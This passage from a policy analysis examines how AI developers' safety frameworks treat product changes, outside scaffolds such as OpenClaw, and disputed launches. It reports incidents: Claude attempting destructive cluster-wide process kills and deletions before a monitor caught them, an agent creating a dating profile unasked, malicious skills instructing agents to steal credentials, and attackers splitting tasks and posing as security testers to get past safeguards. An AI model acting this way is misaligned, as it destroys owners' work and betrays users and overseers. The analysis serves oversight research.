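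Auto mode could still matter to that policy, because Anthropic's staff also use it by default and the company considers misalignment more dangerous in internal use than in customers' use. In one internal session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips, but auto mode flagged the commands in time.

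Anthropic changed the public default a month after the coverage date of its August Risk Report, so the policy didn't require that report to cover the change. When Anthropic announced the change, it didn't mention any review under the policy.

The case for leaving most features to ordinary review is strong. Of the eight entries in Anthropic's release notes for July 2026, only one announced a new model. The others included a monthly recap of each person's conversations and a simpler way to set up health-privacy compliance. Testing those features for their effect on biological weapons would waste the time of people who could be testing the next model. The likely harms from most features are misdirected emails, deleted files and leaked personal details, which product, privacy and security staff understand better than specialists in catastrophic risk. Those staff can also study how people use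 the real interface, which is how Anthropic learned that users approve 97% of permission requests.

Ordinary review is also fast. OpenAI's first remedy for sycophancy was a new system prompt on Sunday night, which was itself a product change. If every prompt edit had needed a full framework assessment, the flawed version would have stayed in use longer.

Withdrawing a model quickly helps less when the harm is irreversible. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model, but doing so wouldn't have undone a cyberattack that the model had already helped with. Ordinary review can therefore handle most features only if it passes the few dangerous ones to the people who apply the framework. In OpenAI's 2025 account, the check for severe harm depends on whether the model is potentially at the frontier. A powerful new feature on an older model could pass every other check without anyone considering severe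 harm, unless someone recognised it as one of the "significant new features" in the Preparedness Framework.

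## Who reviews scaffolds and tools built by other companies?

In most cases, nobody has to review other companies' scaffolds and tools before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic let outside companies build agents on their models under usage policies, which list forbidden uses and make the builder responsible for what the agent does. The model's developer looks for violations in the text that passes through its servers, but that text leaves out much of what makes an agent risky. This arrangement covers a lot of software. Anthropic (2025) noted in its September 2025 usage policy update that its models power many of the world's leading coding agents.

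### What the model's developer can see

Suppose the company with the coding assistant has no model of its own and rents one through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. When a programmer types a message, the company's software sends the model's developer a block of text containing the standing instructions, the conversation so far, and each tool's name and description. The model may reply with a command to run, such as one that deletes a folder. The company's software decides whether to run the command and sends the result back in its next request.

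The model's developer can therefore read the description of a tool and the model's request to use it. The developer can't inspect the tool's code unless the tool runs on the developer's own servers. It also can't tell whether a command ran on a spare test machine or a customer's main database, unless that information appears in the text.

The table shows how the month-eight update would look to the developer.

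| Change | What reaches the model's developer | What stays with the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Any notes the assistant adds to a prompt | The rest of the notes, and who can edit them |
| New tool | Its description, the model's requests and the reported results | Its code, its passwords and any effects it doesn't report |
| Background running | More requests, some at odd hours | Whether anyone is supervising |
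| Automatic approval | Usually nothing | The change itself |

Automatic approval is the hardest to notice because the model's request to run a command looks the same whether a person or software approves it. California's SB 53 also wouldn't require the company to have a safety framework, because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

An AI product can combine work from several companies. For the shopkeeper's reordering agent, one company might have trained the model, another built the agent, and a wholesaler supplied the tool that places orders. If four hundred boxes of candles are ordered by mistake, the model developer's terms will mostly put the responsibility on the builder and the shopkeeper.

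Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes the people who build or deploy an agent responsible for its actions "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for whatever their dots do and for overseeing them suitably. Under the same terms, OpenAI may review the outside apps that people connect to ChatGPT but does not have to, and customers use those apps at their own risk. App builders may not imply that OpenAI has certified their work. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on users, who usually know the least about how the tools work.

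A few rules do affect how a builder designs the scaffold. OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, credit and critical infrastructure. Anthropic has detailed requirements for hardware that could injure someone and acts on the model's output without human approval:

- a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time
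- the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services
- the equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose

A builder who connected Claude to a warehouse robot couldn't rely on a prompt telling it to move slowly. This is a good rule for a whole system, and it would still be useful if the builder switched to another model. But Anthropic leaves it to the builder to follow the rule.

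Anthropic's guide for agent builders, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, lists prohibited uses such as secretly tracking people, flooding crisis helplines and installing malware. It doesn't mention any check before launch. Tools listed in Anthropic's directories must meet a separate policy, but a builder can connect a model to a tool that isn't listed there.

### Approval for resellers

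OpenAI used to approve outside applications in advance. According to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, provided they followed the rules. Two weeks later, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead.

On November 20, 2026, OpenAI began to require approval again, but only for services that give other people direct access to its models. These include routers and gateways, which pass requests on to models from one or more developers. An application doesn't need approval just because it uses a model to power its own features. A company that gives GPT-6 Astra a shell on ten thousand customers' computers may therefore not need approval, even though a company that only forwards text to Astra does.

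The rule makes more sense as a way to protect monitoring. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, says that OpenAI relies partly on safeguards trained into the model and partly on the systems and people around it. A reseller can put thousands of users behind one account, so OpenAI sees a single caller. One such service, b.ai, has more than two million users and promotes anonymous payment. Approved services must investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), and it would be hard for b.ai to investigate a user it can't identify. Huxiu also points to commercial motives, since cheap resellers take business from OpenAI and could help competitors train models on its outputs.

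Resellers can also interfere with the agents that depend on them. Huxiu describes a test of 28 paid and 400 free reseller services. Nine inserted malicious code, and 17 targeted cloud passwords that researchers had planted as bait. In a separate audit, 45.83% of model identity checks failed. A builder who chose a model with a published safety assessment could unknowingly be running a different one.

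### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best example of how much an outsider can add to existing models. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and give it instructions through an ordinary messaging app.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's design as of February 2026. When a message arrives, a program on the user's computer called the gateway collects the chat history, the tools the agent may use and any relevant skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, and sends them to the model. OpenClaw's default agent, Pi, can write code and run programs. According to Adversa AI, a security company, OpenClaw operates with the full privileges of the user's account and often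 runs unattended. OpenClaw therefore gave models memory, tools, broad permissions and the ability to run in the background, even though none of the models' developers had released an update.

OpenClaw gained 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub in the 14 weeks from its first release to March 2. Adversa AI cites a count by Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices, that found about 1,000 publicly exposed copies and then more than 21,000 less than a week later. Neither figure measures the number of users, because people star projects they never install, and a properly configured copy wouldn't be exposed. For most of those 14 weeks, Anthropic still had its rule on retesting after six months of accumulated improvements, and the whole period could have fallen between two assessments.

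Criminals also quickly began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, where publishing required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills there, 335 of them apparently from one campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts. Once installed, a skill directed the agent to find passwords and other credentials on the user's computer and send them to the attackers.

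An agent could also surprise its owner when no attacker is involved. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that permissions can remain valid across sessions, so the agent may later use them for something the user didn't anticipate. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said he set up his agent to explore what it could do. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening possible matches.

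Security companies reviewed OpenClaw, but only after its release. *ASTELD* (2026) summarises assessments by five organisations. Microsoft advised people to run OpenClaw on a separate virtual machine and keep it away from their main accounts. Trend Micro told companies to treat it as carefully as a server running their business. *ASTELD* concludes that the problems came from basic design decisions, such as storing passwords in plain text and not vetting the marketplace, and that isolated patches couldn't fix them. Testing Claude or GPT by itself wouldn't have revealed either problem.

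These reviews were fast and public, but the reviewers had no power to delay a release. They looked for ways criminals could steal data or hijack the agent, and did not check whether OpenClaw brought any model closer to a capability threshold.

The model developers' best-known responses had little to do with their safety frameworks. Anthropic objected on trademark grounds to Clawdbot, the name OpenClaw was using in January. OpenAI recruited Steinberger in February, with a new foundation to look after the project. Anthropic's usage policy now bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions without authorisation. By July, people who signed in to Pi with a Claude subscription saw a notice that outside scaffolds cost extra, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). Pricing gives Anthropic some influence over which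 scaffolds people use, but it doesn't replace examining them.

OpenAI has also described how it secures persistent agents like OpenClaw on its own systems, using a sandbox, automatic review of actions and a separate identity for the agent. Other users have to arrange such protections themselves. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, still didn't turn on its sandbox by default. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) later added support for apps based on MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and a way for users to discover installed skills.

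Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a framework assessment of its models running in OpenClaw, though some existing rules could arguably have required one. The EU code's rule on changed integrations isn't limited to the developer's own systems. OpenAI's version mentions only integrations into OpenAI's systems, so running a model in an outside agent would have to qualify as a change in the model's use. If no such rule applies, a framework can account for outside scaffolds only in advance, by testing the model with a strong scaffold and leaving a large enough safety margin.

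### Do the safeguards travel with the model?

A model developer could reply that it doesn't need to review every scaffold, because its protections apply wherever the model is used. A model that has learned to refuse to help make a pathogen should refuse in someone else's agent as well as in the developer's own app. The developer's classifiers can also check the request in both cases, provided the model runs on the developer's servers. OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

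This reply is convincing when the text itself is dangerous. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are recognisable whichever software sent the request. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and warns an organisation that repeatedly exceeds the high-risk thresholds. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. It may also block individual users for suspicious activity involving biology or chemistry.

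But OpenAI needs the builder's help to single out one user. It recommends, but doesn't require, that builders attach a "safety identifier", a code for each end user that doesn't reveal who they are. The identifiers don't carry over from one API to another, and OpenAI relies on the builder to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

Monitoring is less reliable when the harm depends on where an action takes place, because the text the classifier checks may be identical in a harmless case and a disastrous one. The classifier would have been even less likely to stop Luo's agent from writing a dating profile, since millions of people might deliberately ask for one.

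The scaffold can also weaken the protections that stay with the model when another company builds on it. Gringras found that Llama 4 refused fewer unsafe requests when questions were split into pieces. A builder can also send different steps to different companies' models, so that no model developer sees the whole task. This takes little effort, because a router such as OpenRouter offers more than 300 models through one interface.

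Monitoring can catch a scaffold that nobody announced or submitted for review, but sometimes only after it has done harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by attackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. They had built their own scaffold around Claude Code and used it against about thirty organisations. They divided the work into tasks that looked harmless individually and told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. No launch review could have covered this scaffold, because the attackers had built it themselves.

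### When the weights are public

A developer loses even this limited view when it releases a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately, so the developer receives no prompts and has no account to suspend. The released model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this with a modest amount of further training.

Chinese developers have adapted OpenClaw for DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public. A person who runs both on their own machine has an agent that no model developer can observe. If they rent the model from a hosting company instead, that company could monitor how the agent uses it, but DeepSeek still could not.

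OpenAI and Meta therefore have good reason to count the release of weights among the changes that can trigger a new assessment. If somebody builds a dangerous scaffold for a hosted model a year after launch, the developer can withdraw the model. Released weights can't be withdrawn, so the developer needs to consider such scaffolds before releasing them.

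## Can outsiders tell whether a trigger was met?

Outsiders can often show that a company's system has improved a great deal, but they can rarely show that the improvement met the company's own trigger. Two well-documented disputes concern Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think and OpenAI's April 2025 release of GPT-4.1. In both cases, critics pointed to higher scores and a missing safety document. The company replied that its rules didn't require what the critics were asking for, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide who was right.

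### Seven days in February

Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. When Google brought it to Gemini 3 subscribers, Doshi (2025) described "a meaningful improvement in reasoning capabilities" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published on February 12, 2026, Google announced a "major upgrade" to the mode and reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, whose risks Google DeepMind had assessed in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, had scored 31.1%.

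Google published no safety results with the upgrade. It did release Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which explains only how the company ran the benchmarks. For the previous generation of the mode, it had published a separate card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which included the rule on "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", was in force at the time. Google DeepMind looked for such increases using automated benchmarks in areas that included reasoning, so the critics were citing the kind of evidence the company relied on. But the rule required Google to carry out an assessment and didn't mention publishing one, so the missing card couldn't prove a breach.

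Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, asked Google about it. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations before concluding that the launch was safe. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the next release, says Google's corrected position was that it didn't think the framework required new tests, but that it had run some and would share them shortly.

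Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the upgrade. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full framework evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The scores below come from Google's launch posts and the benchmark table in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of the card.

| System | Release | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Safety results at launch |
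|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | 37.5% | Framework report |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 4, 2025 | 45.1%, with code execution | 41.0% | None in the launch post |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | February 12, 2026 | 84.6% | 48.4% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One week later | 77.1% | 44.4% | Summary of a full evaluation |

Google's pages confirm the scores, the framework's wording and the lack of safety results on February 12. Google's replies to the critics appear only in the critics' accounts. The launch post didn't name the model underlying the upgraded mode. The claim that it was already Gemini 3.1 Pro is a strong inference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own scored 77.1% and Google evaluated the new model mainly in Deep Think mode.

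If the inference is right, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 46.0 points of the rise from 31.1% to 84.6%, and turning on Deep Think accounts for the other 7.5. Deep Think had added 14.0 points to the older model's score, and *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that it did so at about 100 times the cost. On that inference, most of the increase that critics cited would come from an unannounced model, and Google's argument that the old evaluations still applied would fail.

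The evaluation found much less change in dangerous abilities. Relative to the computing power it used, Deep Think did considerably worse than the standard mode on cyberattacks, and it showed no sign of greater ability even with a lot of computing power. On a test of AI research skills, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human baseline, still below the level at which Google would raise an alert. The model also succeeded in almost every attempt at three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently.

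These results support Google's view that the launch was acceptable under its framework. They don't settle whether the trigger was met, because the trigger in version 3.0 depended on whether performance had materially increased, and a system can get much better at puzzles without becoming much more dangerous. Performance had increased materially by any ordinary meaning of the word. Google may still have complied, since it eventually ran a full evaluation, but the card gives no dates for the tests, so a reader can't tell whether Google finished them before February 12.

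### A new model or a new scaffold?

For a week, people argued about Deep Think as though Google had only improved the software around an old model. That was probably not the case, but the dispute is still useful for thinking about product changes.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics were missing the larger problem. Many safety frameworks were written before developers could greatly improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power to reason. He wrote that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more computing power could already outperform Deep Think. In his view, developers should estimate what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of computing and a really good scaffold. If every developer did this at launch, a later mode like Deep Think would add little risk that the original tests hadn't covered.

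*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* argues that if Google's scaffold was no better than one outsiders could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a comparable scaffold at launch, and that if the scaffold was appreciably better, it needed its own tests. It adds that working out how to spend $1,000 well on one question is much of the difficulty, so a company that sells this as a simple option gives attackers something new.

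This is a sensible test, but to apply it an outsider would need to know which model Deep Think used, how the scaffold worked, and what scaffold Google had used in November. Google had published none of this when the dispute began. Which rules apply can depend on whether the company says a system is a new model, and users of a hosted service can't inspect the weights to check that claim.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

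OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, at first only through its API. *GPT-4.1* (Willison, 2025) reported that the model scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. OpenAI published no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a separate one because it wasn't a frontier model.

There were arguments for and against calling GPT-4.1 a frontier model. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-4.1* that the model "substantially improves upon GPT‑4o in frontend coding" and that paid graders preferred its websites 80% of the time. But a model can improve on its predecessor without reaching the frontier, and better websites are weak evidence of an ability to cause catastrophe. To settle the question, an outsider would have needed OpenAI's definition of "frontier" and the results of its strongest models, including unreleased ones.

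OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, a day after it launched GPT-4.1, and the o3 system card describes o3 as the first launch under the new version. GPT-4.1 therefore came out under the 2023 framework, which promised continual testing. The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 doesn't show that OpenAI skipped those tests.

GPT-4.1 was a new model, so the dispute isn't evidence about how OpenAI treats new tools or permissions. OpenAI had planned to keep GPT-4.1 only in the API but later added it to ChatGPT because users asked for it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. That was closer to a product change, because it changed who could use the model and through what product. Only OpenAI was in a position to judge whether it was a "significant change in the deployment conditions" under version 2.

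Such disputes tend to end up in the press. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it told reporters on April 2, 2025, that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025). Almost five months later, 60 UK lawmakers accused the company of breaking the public reporting commitments it had made at an international summit, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They did so in an open letter, which can embarrass a company but can't compel it to show its tests.

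### What an outsider would need to see

Most of the disagreement is about a few adjectives. Each compares the system with something, and the company usually keeps at least part of that comparison private.

| Wording | Whose rule | Evidence needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The underlying model, the earlier scores, and the size of increase the company counts as material |
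| "a substantial increase in the capability frontier" | OpenAI | The best results of OpenAI's existing systems, including internal ones |
| "significant change in the deployment conditions" | OpenAI | The old and new conditions, and the reports that the change might make inapplicable |
| "significantly more capable" | Anthropic | Comparable tests of every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed |
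| "materially undermined" | EU code of practice | The original explanation of why the risks were acceptable |

Google wrote in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that it tests models "at a fixed cadence" and after "a significant capability jump". Its framework doesn't give the interval, so outsiders can't check whether Google has kept to it.

Public benchmarks help outsiders only with changes in capability. Deep Think attracted attention because Google advertised its scores. A company that makes command approval automatic has no higher score to advertise. To assess that change, outsiders would need the old risk argument, the new default, and data on how often users had stopped something harmful. This may be why the best-known disputes concern models and modes. The lack of similar disputes about memory or permissions is poor evidence that companies have reviewed those changes well.

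A numerical rule makes a breach easier to see, though a company can still dispute whether the number applies. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the same test. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the threshold irrelevant to a coding model. Critics could still compare the model's public rate with the limit, which they couldn't do if the rule relied on a word like "meaningful".

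It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a trigger was met when a company and its critics read the framework differently. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity without applying all the misalignment safeguards that critics thought this rating required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the text clear. Under OpenAI's reading, an outsider would have needed evidence about the model's autonomy that OpenAI itself didn't have, because it had no robust way to measure that ability.

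### When the rule changes as well

Google DeepMind replaced the wording at issue in the Deep Think dispute two months later, so anyone judging an old launch has to find the rule that applied at the time of the launch. A developer's account of a revision should make this easier. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often such accounts identify what changed.

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers that had published one. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. From these Zhu compared twelve consecutive pairs and traced 710 commitments, recording whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document, or was new. A change counted as material if it altered any of the following:

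- the scope of the commitment
- its threshold or trigger
- who had to act
- how strong the obligation was
- what the company would disclose
- what had to follow from a result

xAI had published no account for any of its four pairs. In the other eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes. The developers clearly announced 140 of them and partially announced 134, for example by naming the class of commitment without its new direction. They left 118 unmentioned. The share of changes that a reader couldn't fully identify was therefore (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%. Counting only the unmentioned ones gives 118 / 392, or 30%.

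A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 entries. Three fresh runs of the model then produced different codes for 249 entries, so Zhu re-examined all of those. New instances of the model coded them again without access to the earlier answers, which led to 37 more corrections. The re-examinations barely changed the stricter figure, which had been 67%, but reduced the other from 53% to 30%.

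No person other than Zhu coded the texts, and two other Claude models often differed on which announcements were full and which were partial. Their classifications would have lowered the stricter rate by three to six percentage points on the sample they checked. The finding that developers fail to identify a large share of changes seems fairly solid, but the exact percentages depend on what counts as a full announcement.

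Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. On the stricter measure, which counts only full announcements, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If partial announcements also count, the figures fall to 33% and 30%. Developers seem about as likely to mention the area of a change when they loosen a rule as when they tighten one, but less likely to explain the change. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives.

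Changes to triggers and thresholds follow a similar pattern. Developers left only 18% of them unmentioned but didn't fully identify 60%. The clearest example for product changes is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0. Anthropic announced the new schedule for Risk Reports but didn't say it had dropped the trigger that required a comprehensive test after a fourfold rise in effective compute. This was coded as a silent removal in the first round, but on re-examination Zhu counted the reporting schedule as a weaker replacement and the change as partially announced.

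Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words without making the deletion clear. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would have shown it. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which Zhu describes as the largest. In its changelog for version 3.1, Google DeepMind fully identified eight of the ten commitments it had strengthened but none of the six it had weakened.

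### What reviewers, staff and auditors can check

External reviewers can test a company's reasoning if the company shares it, but they may not learn whether that reasoning influenced a launch. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's public argument that its model lacked the abilities needed to scheme. They found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope. The public documents didn't make clear whether Google DeepMind had used the argument when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5.

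Access to private data helps outsiders judge whether a trigger was met, and METR had such access when it reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report. But Anthropic had already written that report, and it may not write one for a product change it considers immaterial.

Employees can see what outside reviewers often can't, such as which weights a product uses or whether anybody asked the safety team about it. Anthropic has a written policy for reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revised in March 2026. This policy and OpenAI's channel for staff concerns work only if an employee recognises a possible breach. A breach is hard to recognise under Anthropic's rule on models it "determines" to be significantly more capable, because if Anthropic never considers whether a model qualifies, it hasn't clearly broken the rule.

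Procedural audits are best at checking dates, signatures and records. An auditor could establish whether Microsoft screened a model within six months, or whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a case and documented its decision. Gallagher objects that such an audit achieves little if the company has set itself an easy standard. Zhu argues that an auditor who works only from a framework's current text accepts every earlier weakening of it as part of the baseline.

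To check a company's judgement that a new permission default was immaterial, an auditor would need the earlier argument for accepting the risk, the setting before and after the update, and the reasons the company gave at the time. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to record those reasons, so an auditor checking compliance couldn't fault it for having no record.

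## Why do the frameworks centre on models, and does the reasoning hold?

The main justification for frameworks that centre on models is that, if a company tests a model hard enough, the result should also cover the products people later build on it. This reasoning holds well for a model far below every threshold, but much less well for one near or past a threshold. Developers also have more practical reasons, some of which go back to the first frameworks.

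### Rules written for training runs

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic used "scaling" to mean making AI systems more capable through more training compute or better algorithms. It promised to pause scaling if its safety measures fell behind, and said the commitments mainly concerned future, more powerful versions of Claude, not existing uses. A large training run suits this kind of rule because a company plans it well in advance and can stop it partway through.

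Anthropic was also worried about the dangers of merely possessing a powerful model. Someone might steal the weights, or the model might escape while staff were using it. A thief could ignore every limit in the company's products and build any scaffold they liked. To prepare for theft, a company has to assess what a thief could do with the weights, regardless of which products it sells.

This policy did account for scaffolds. A model needed stronger protections if it could do something dangerous either immediately or after improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Anthropic counted scaffolding and tools among those improvements, so its rating of a model was supposed to include any capabilities a cheap scaffold could add later.

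Weights are also stable to test because they are the same on every server, whereas the software around them can change during a test, as SecureBio found with ChatGPT agent. The choice of model often matters a great deal, too. In the coding experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the software issues and the weaker Claude Haiku solved 44% to 49%. Changing the feedback the agents received between rounds made no detectable difference, but feedback is only one part of a scaffold, and the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

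### Slow tests and frequent features

A full assessment takes too long to repeat for every feature. Anthropic used to allow about a month for one. At that rate, assessing the seven product changes in its July 2026 release notes one after another would have taken about seven months.

Some questions take even longer to answer. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea for these policies and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against its models helping with weapons, as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

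Karnofsky thinks companies should try to get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A rule that demands a lot of work for a modest benefit can distract safety staff from more important problems, encourage people to follow its letter instead of its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety rules in general. He was writing about rigid commitments, not product changes, but requiring a weapons test for every new calendar feature would be a good example of what he wants to avoid.

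According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, developers reserve their frameworks for harms that are extreme, credible, and sudden or irreversible, and that existing tools wouldn't enable as easily. They usually examine a particular deployment only if the model has an ability that could lead to such a harm, so for many models, developers may never consider the details of the product.

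Even when a model needs safeguards, a company can often use the same ones in several products, as OpenAI expects to do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping.

### The elicitation-and-headroom argument

These reasons explain why a company would want to skip a test, but not why skipping it would be safe. For that, developers need an argument about elicitation and headroom. The fullest version is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced. With two final steps that extend it to products, the argument runs roughly as follows:

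1. The developer works out how somebody could cause a catastrophe with the model, and which abilities they would need from it.
2. It tests for those abilities without the model's safety training, and with the scaffolding, prompts and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could use.
3. The model scores below the threshold, and the gap is larger than any improvement that better techniques are likely to bring before the next test.
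4. Apart from those later improvements, a product gives its users nothing that the testers didn't have.
5. Therefore, no ordinary product released before the next test can take the model past the threshold.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and it covers even features that nobody has thought of yet.

OpenAI defines part of its Critical threshold for biology in a similar way. A model can meet this part if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then produce a biological threat without human help. The rating depends on what the model could do if connected, so a correct rating would stay the same if a company later sold the model with a robotic laboratory attached.

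### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company tests a model on a set of hacking tasks. With the best available scaffold and no refusals, the model completes 40% of them. The company sets the danger threshold at 60%, which leaves a margin of 20 points. Better scaffolds then add 2 points a month, so after *t* months the same weights can score:

score = 40 + 2*t*

The margin runs out when this reaches 60, after ten months.

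If the next test is due in month six, the company can reasonably leave its products alone until then, because the model will have reached only 52%. But at that second test, 52% is too high, even though it is still below 60%. The model would reach 64% before the third test in month 12, so the company has to strengthen its safeguards or bring the third test forward. At each test, the score has to be below this limit:

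limit = threshold − (monthly gain × months until the next test)

The table applies the formula to different intervals.

| Time between tests | Limit | When the model first exceeds the limit at a test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% | Month 9, with 58% |
| 6 months | 48% | Month 6, with 52% |
| 12 months | 36% | The first test, with 40% |
| No fixed interval | Unknown | Unknown |

A company that tests less often therefore has to act earlier. A company with no date for its next test can't calculate how much headroom it needs, and neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Google DeepMind's framework sets such a date.

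The calculation also shows why frequent testing isn't enough without a forecast. If the company compared each score only with the 60% threshold, it would find the problem in month 12, two months too late, whether it tested every three, six or twelve months.

The hypothetical coding assistant's update arrives in month eight, when the model could score 56%. If memory adds 5 points on top of the usual trend, the score rises to 61%. In month two, the same feature would have raised it to only 49%. An ordinary product change can therefore push a model past a threshold that the original test seemed to rule out, if other improvements have already used up most of the margin.

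### How much headroom is enough?

The steady gain of 2 points a month is the least certain part of the example. *Harness Engineering*, a 2026 study of eleven coding agents, suggests that basic additions, such as a tool for running commands, bring large gains at first, and that later scaffolding brings much smaller ones and mainly makes an agent safer or easier to use. A deliberately minimal agent has scored about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which supports this hypothesis, but nobody has tested it directly.

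If gains do shrink, the margin might never run out. Suppose better scaffolds add 4 points in the first month, and each month's gain is a quarter smaller than the last. The total gain stays below 16 points (4 / (1 − 0.75) = 16), so the model levels off at 56%.

But a stronger model might not follow the same curve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more structured methods when the model was strong but did worse than them when the model was of medium strength. A forecast based on last year's models could therefore be too low for this year's.

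Developers admit that they can't predict these gains well. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, but in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It had no technique for making confident predictions, so it relied on observations and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. In 2025, it still called estimating the effect of future improvements "very difficult".

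Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap in a framework that relied on a "safety buffer". They wanted to know which improvements the developer had tried and how it had forecast later ones. They also pointed out that reasoning models make the problem harder, because giving them more computing power while they answer often improves their results.

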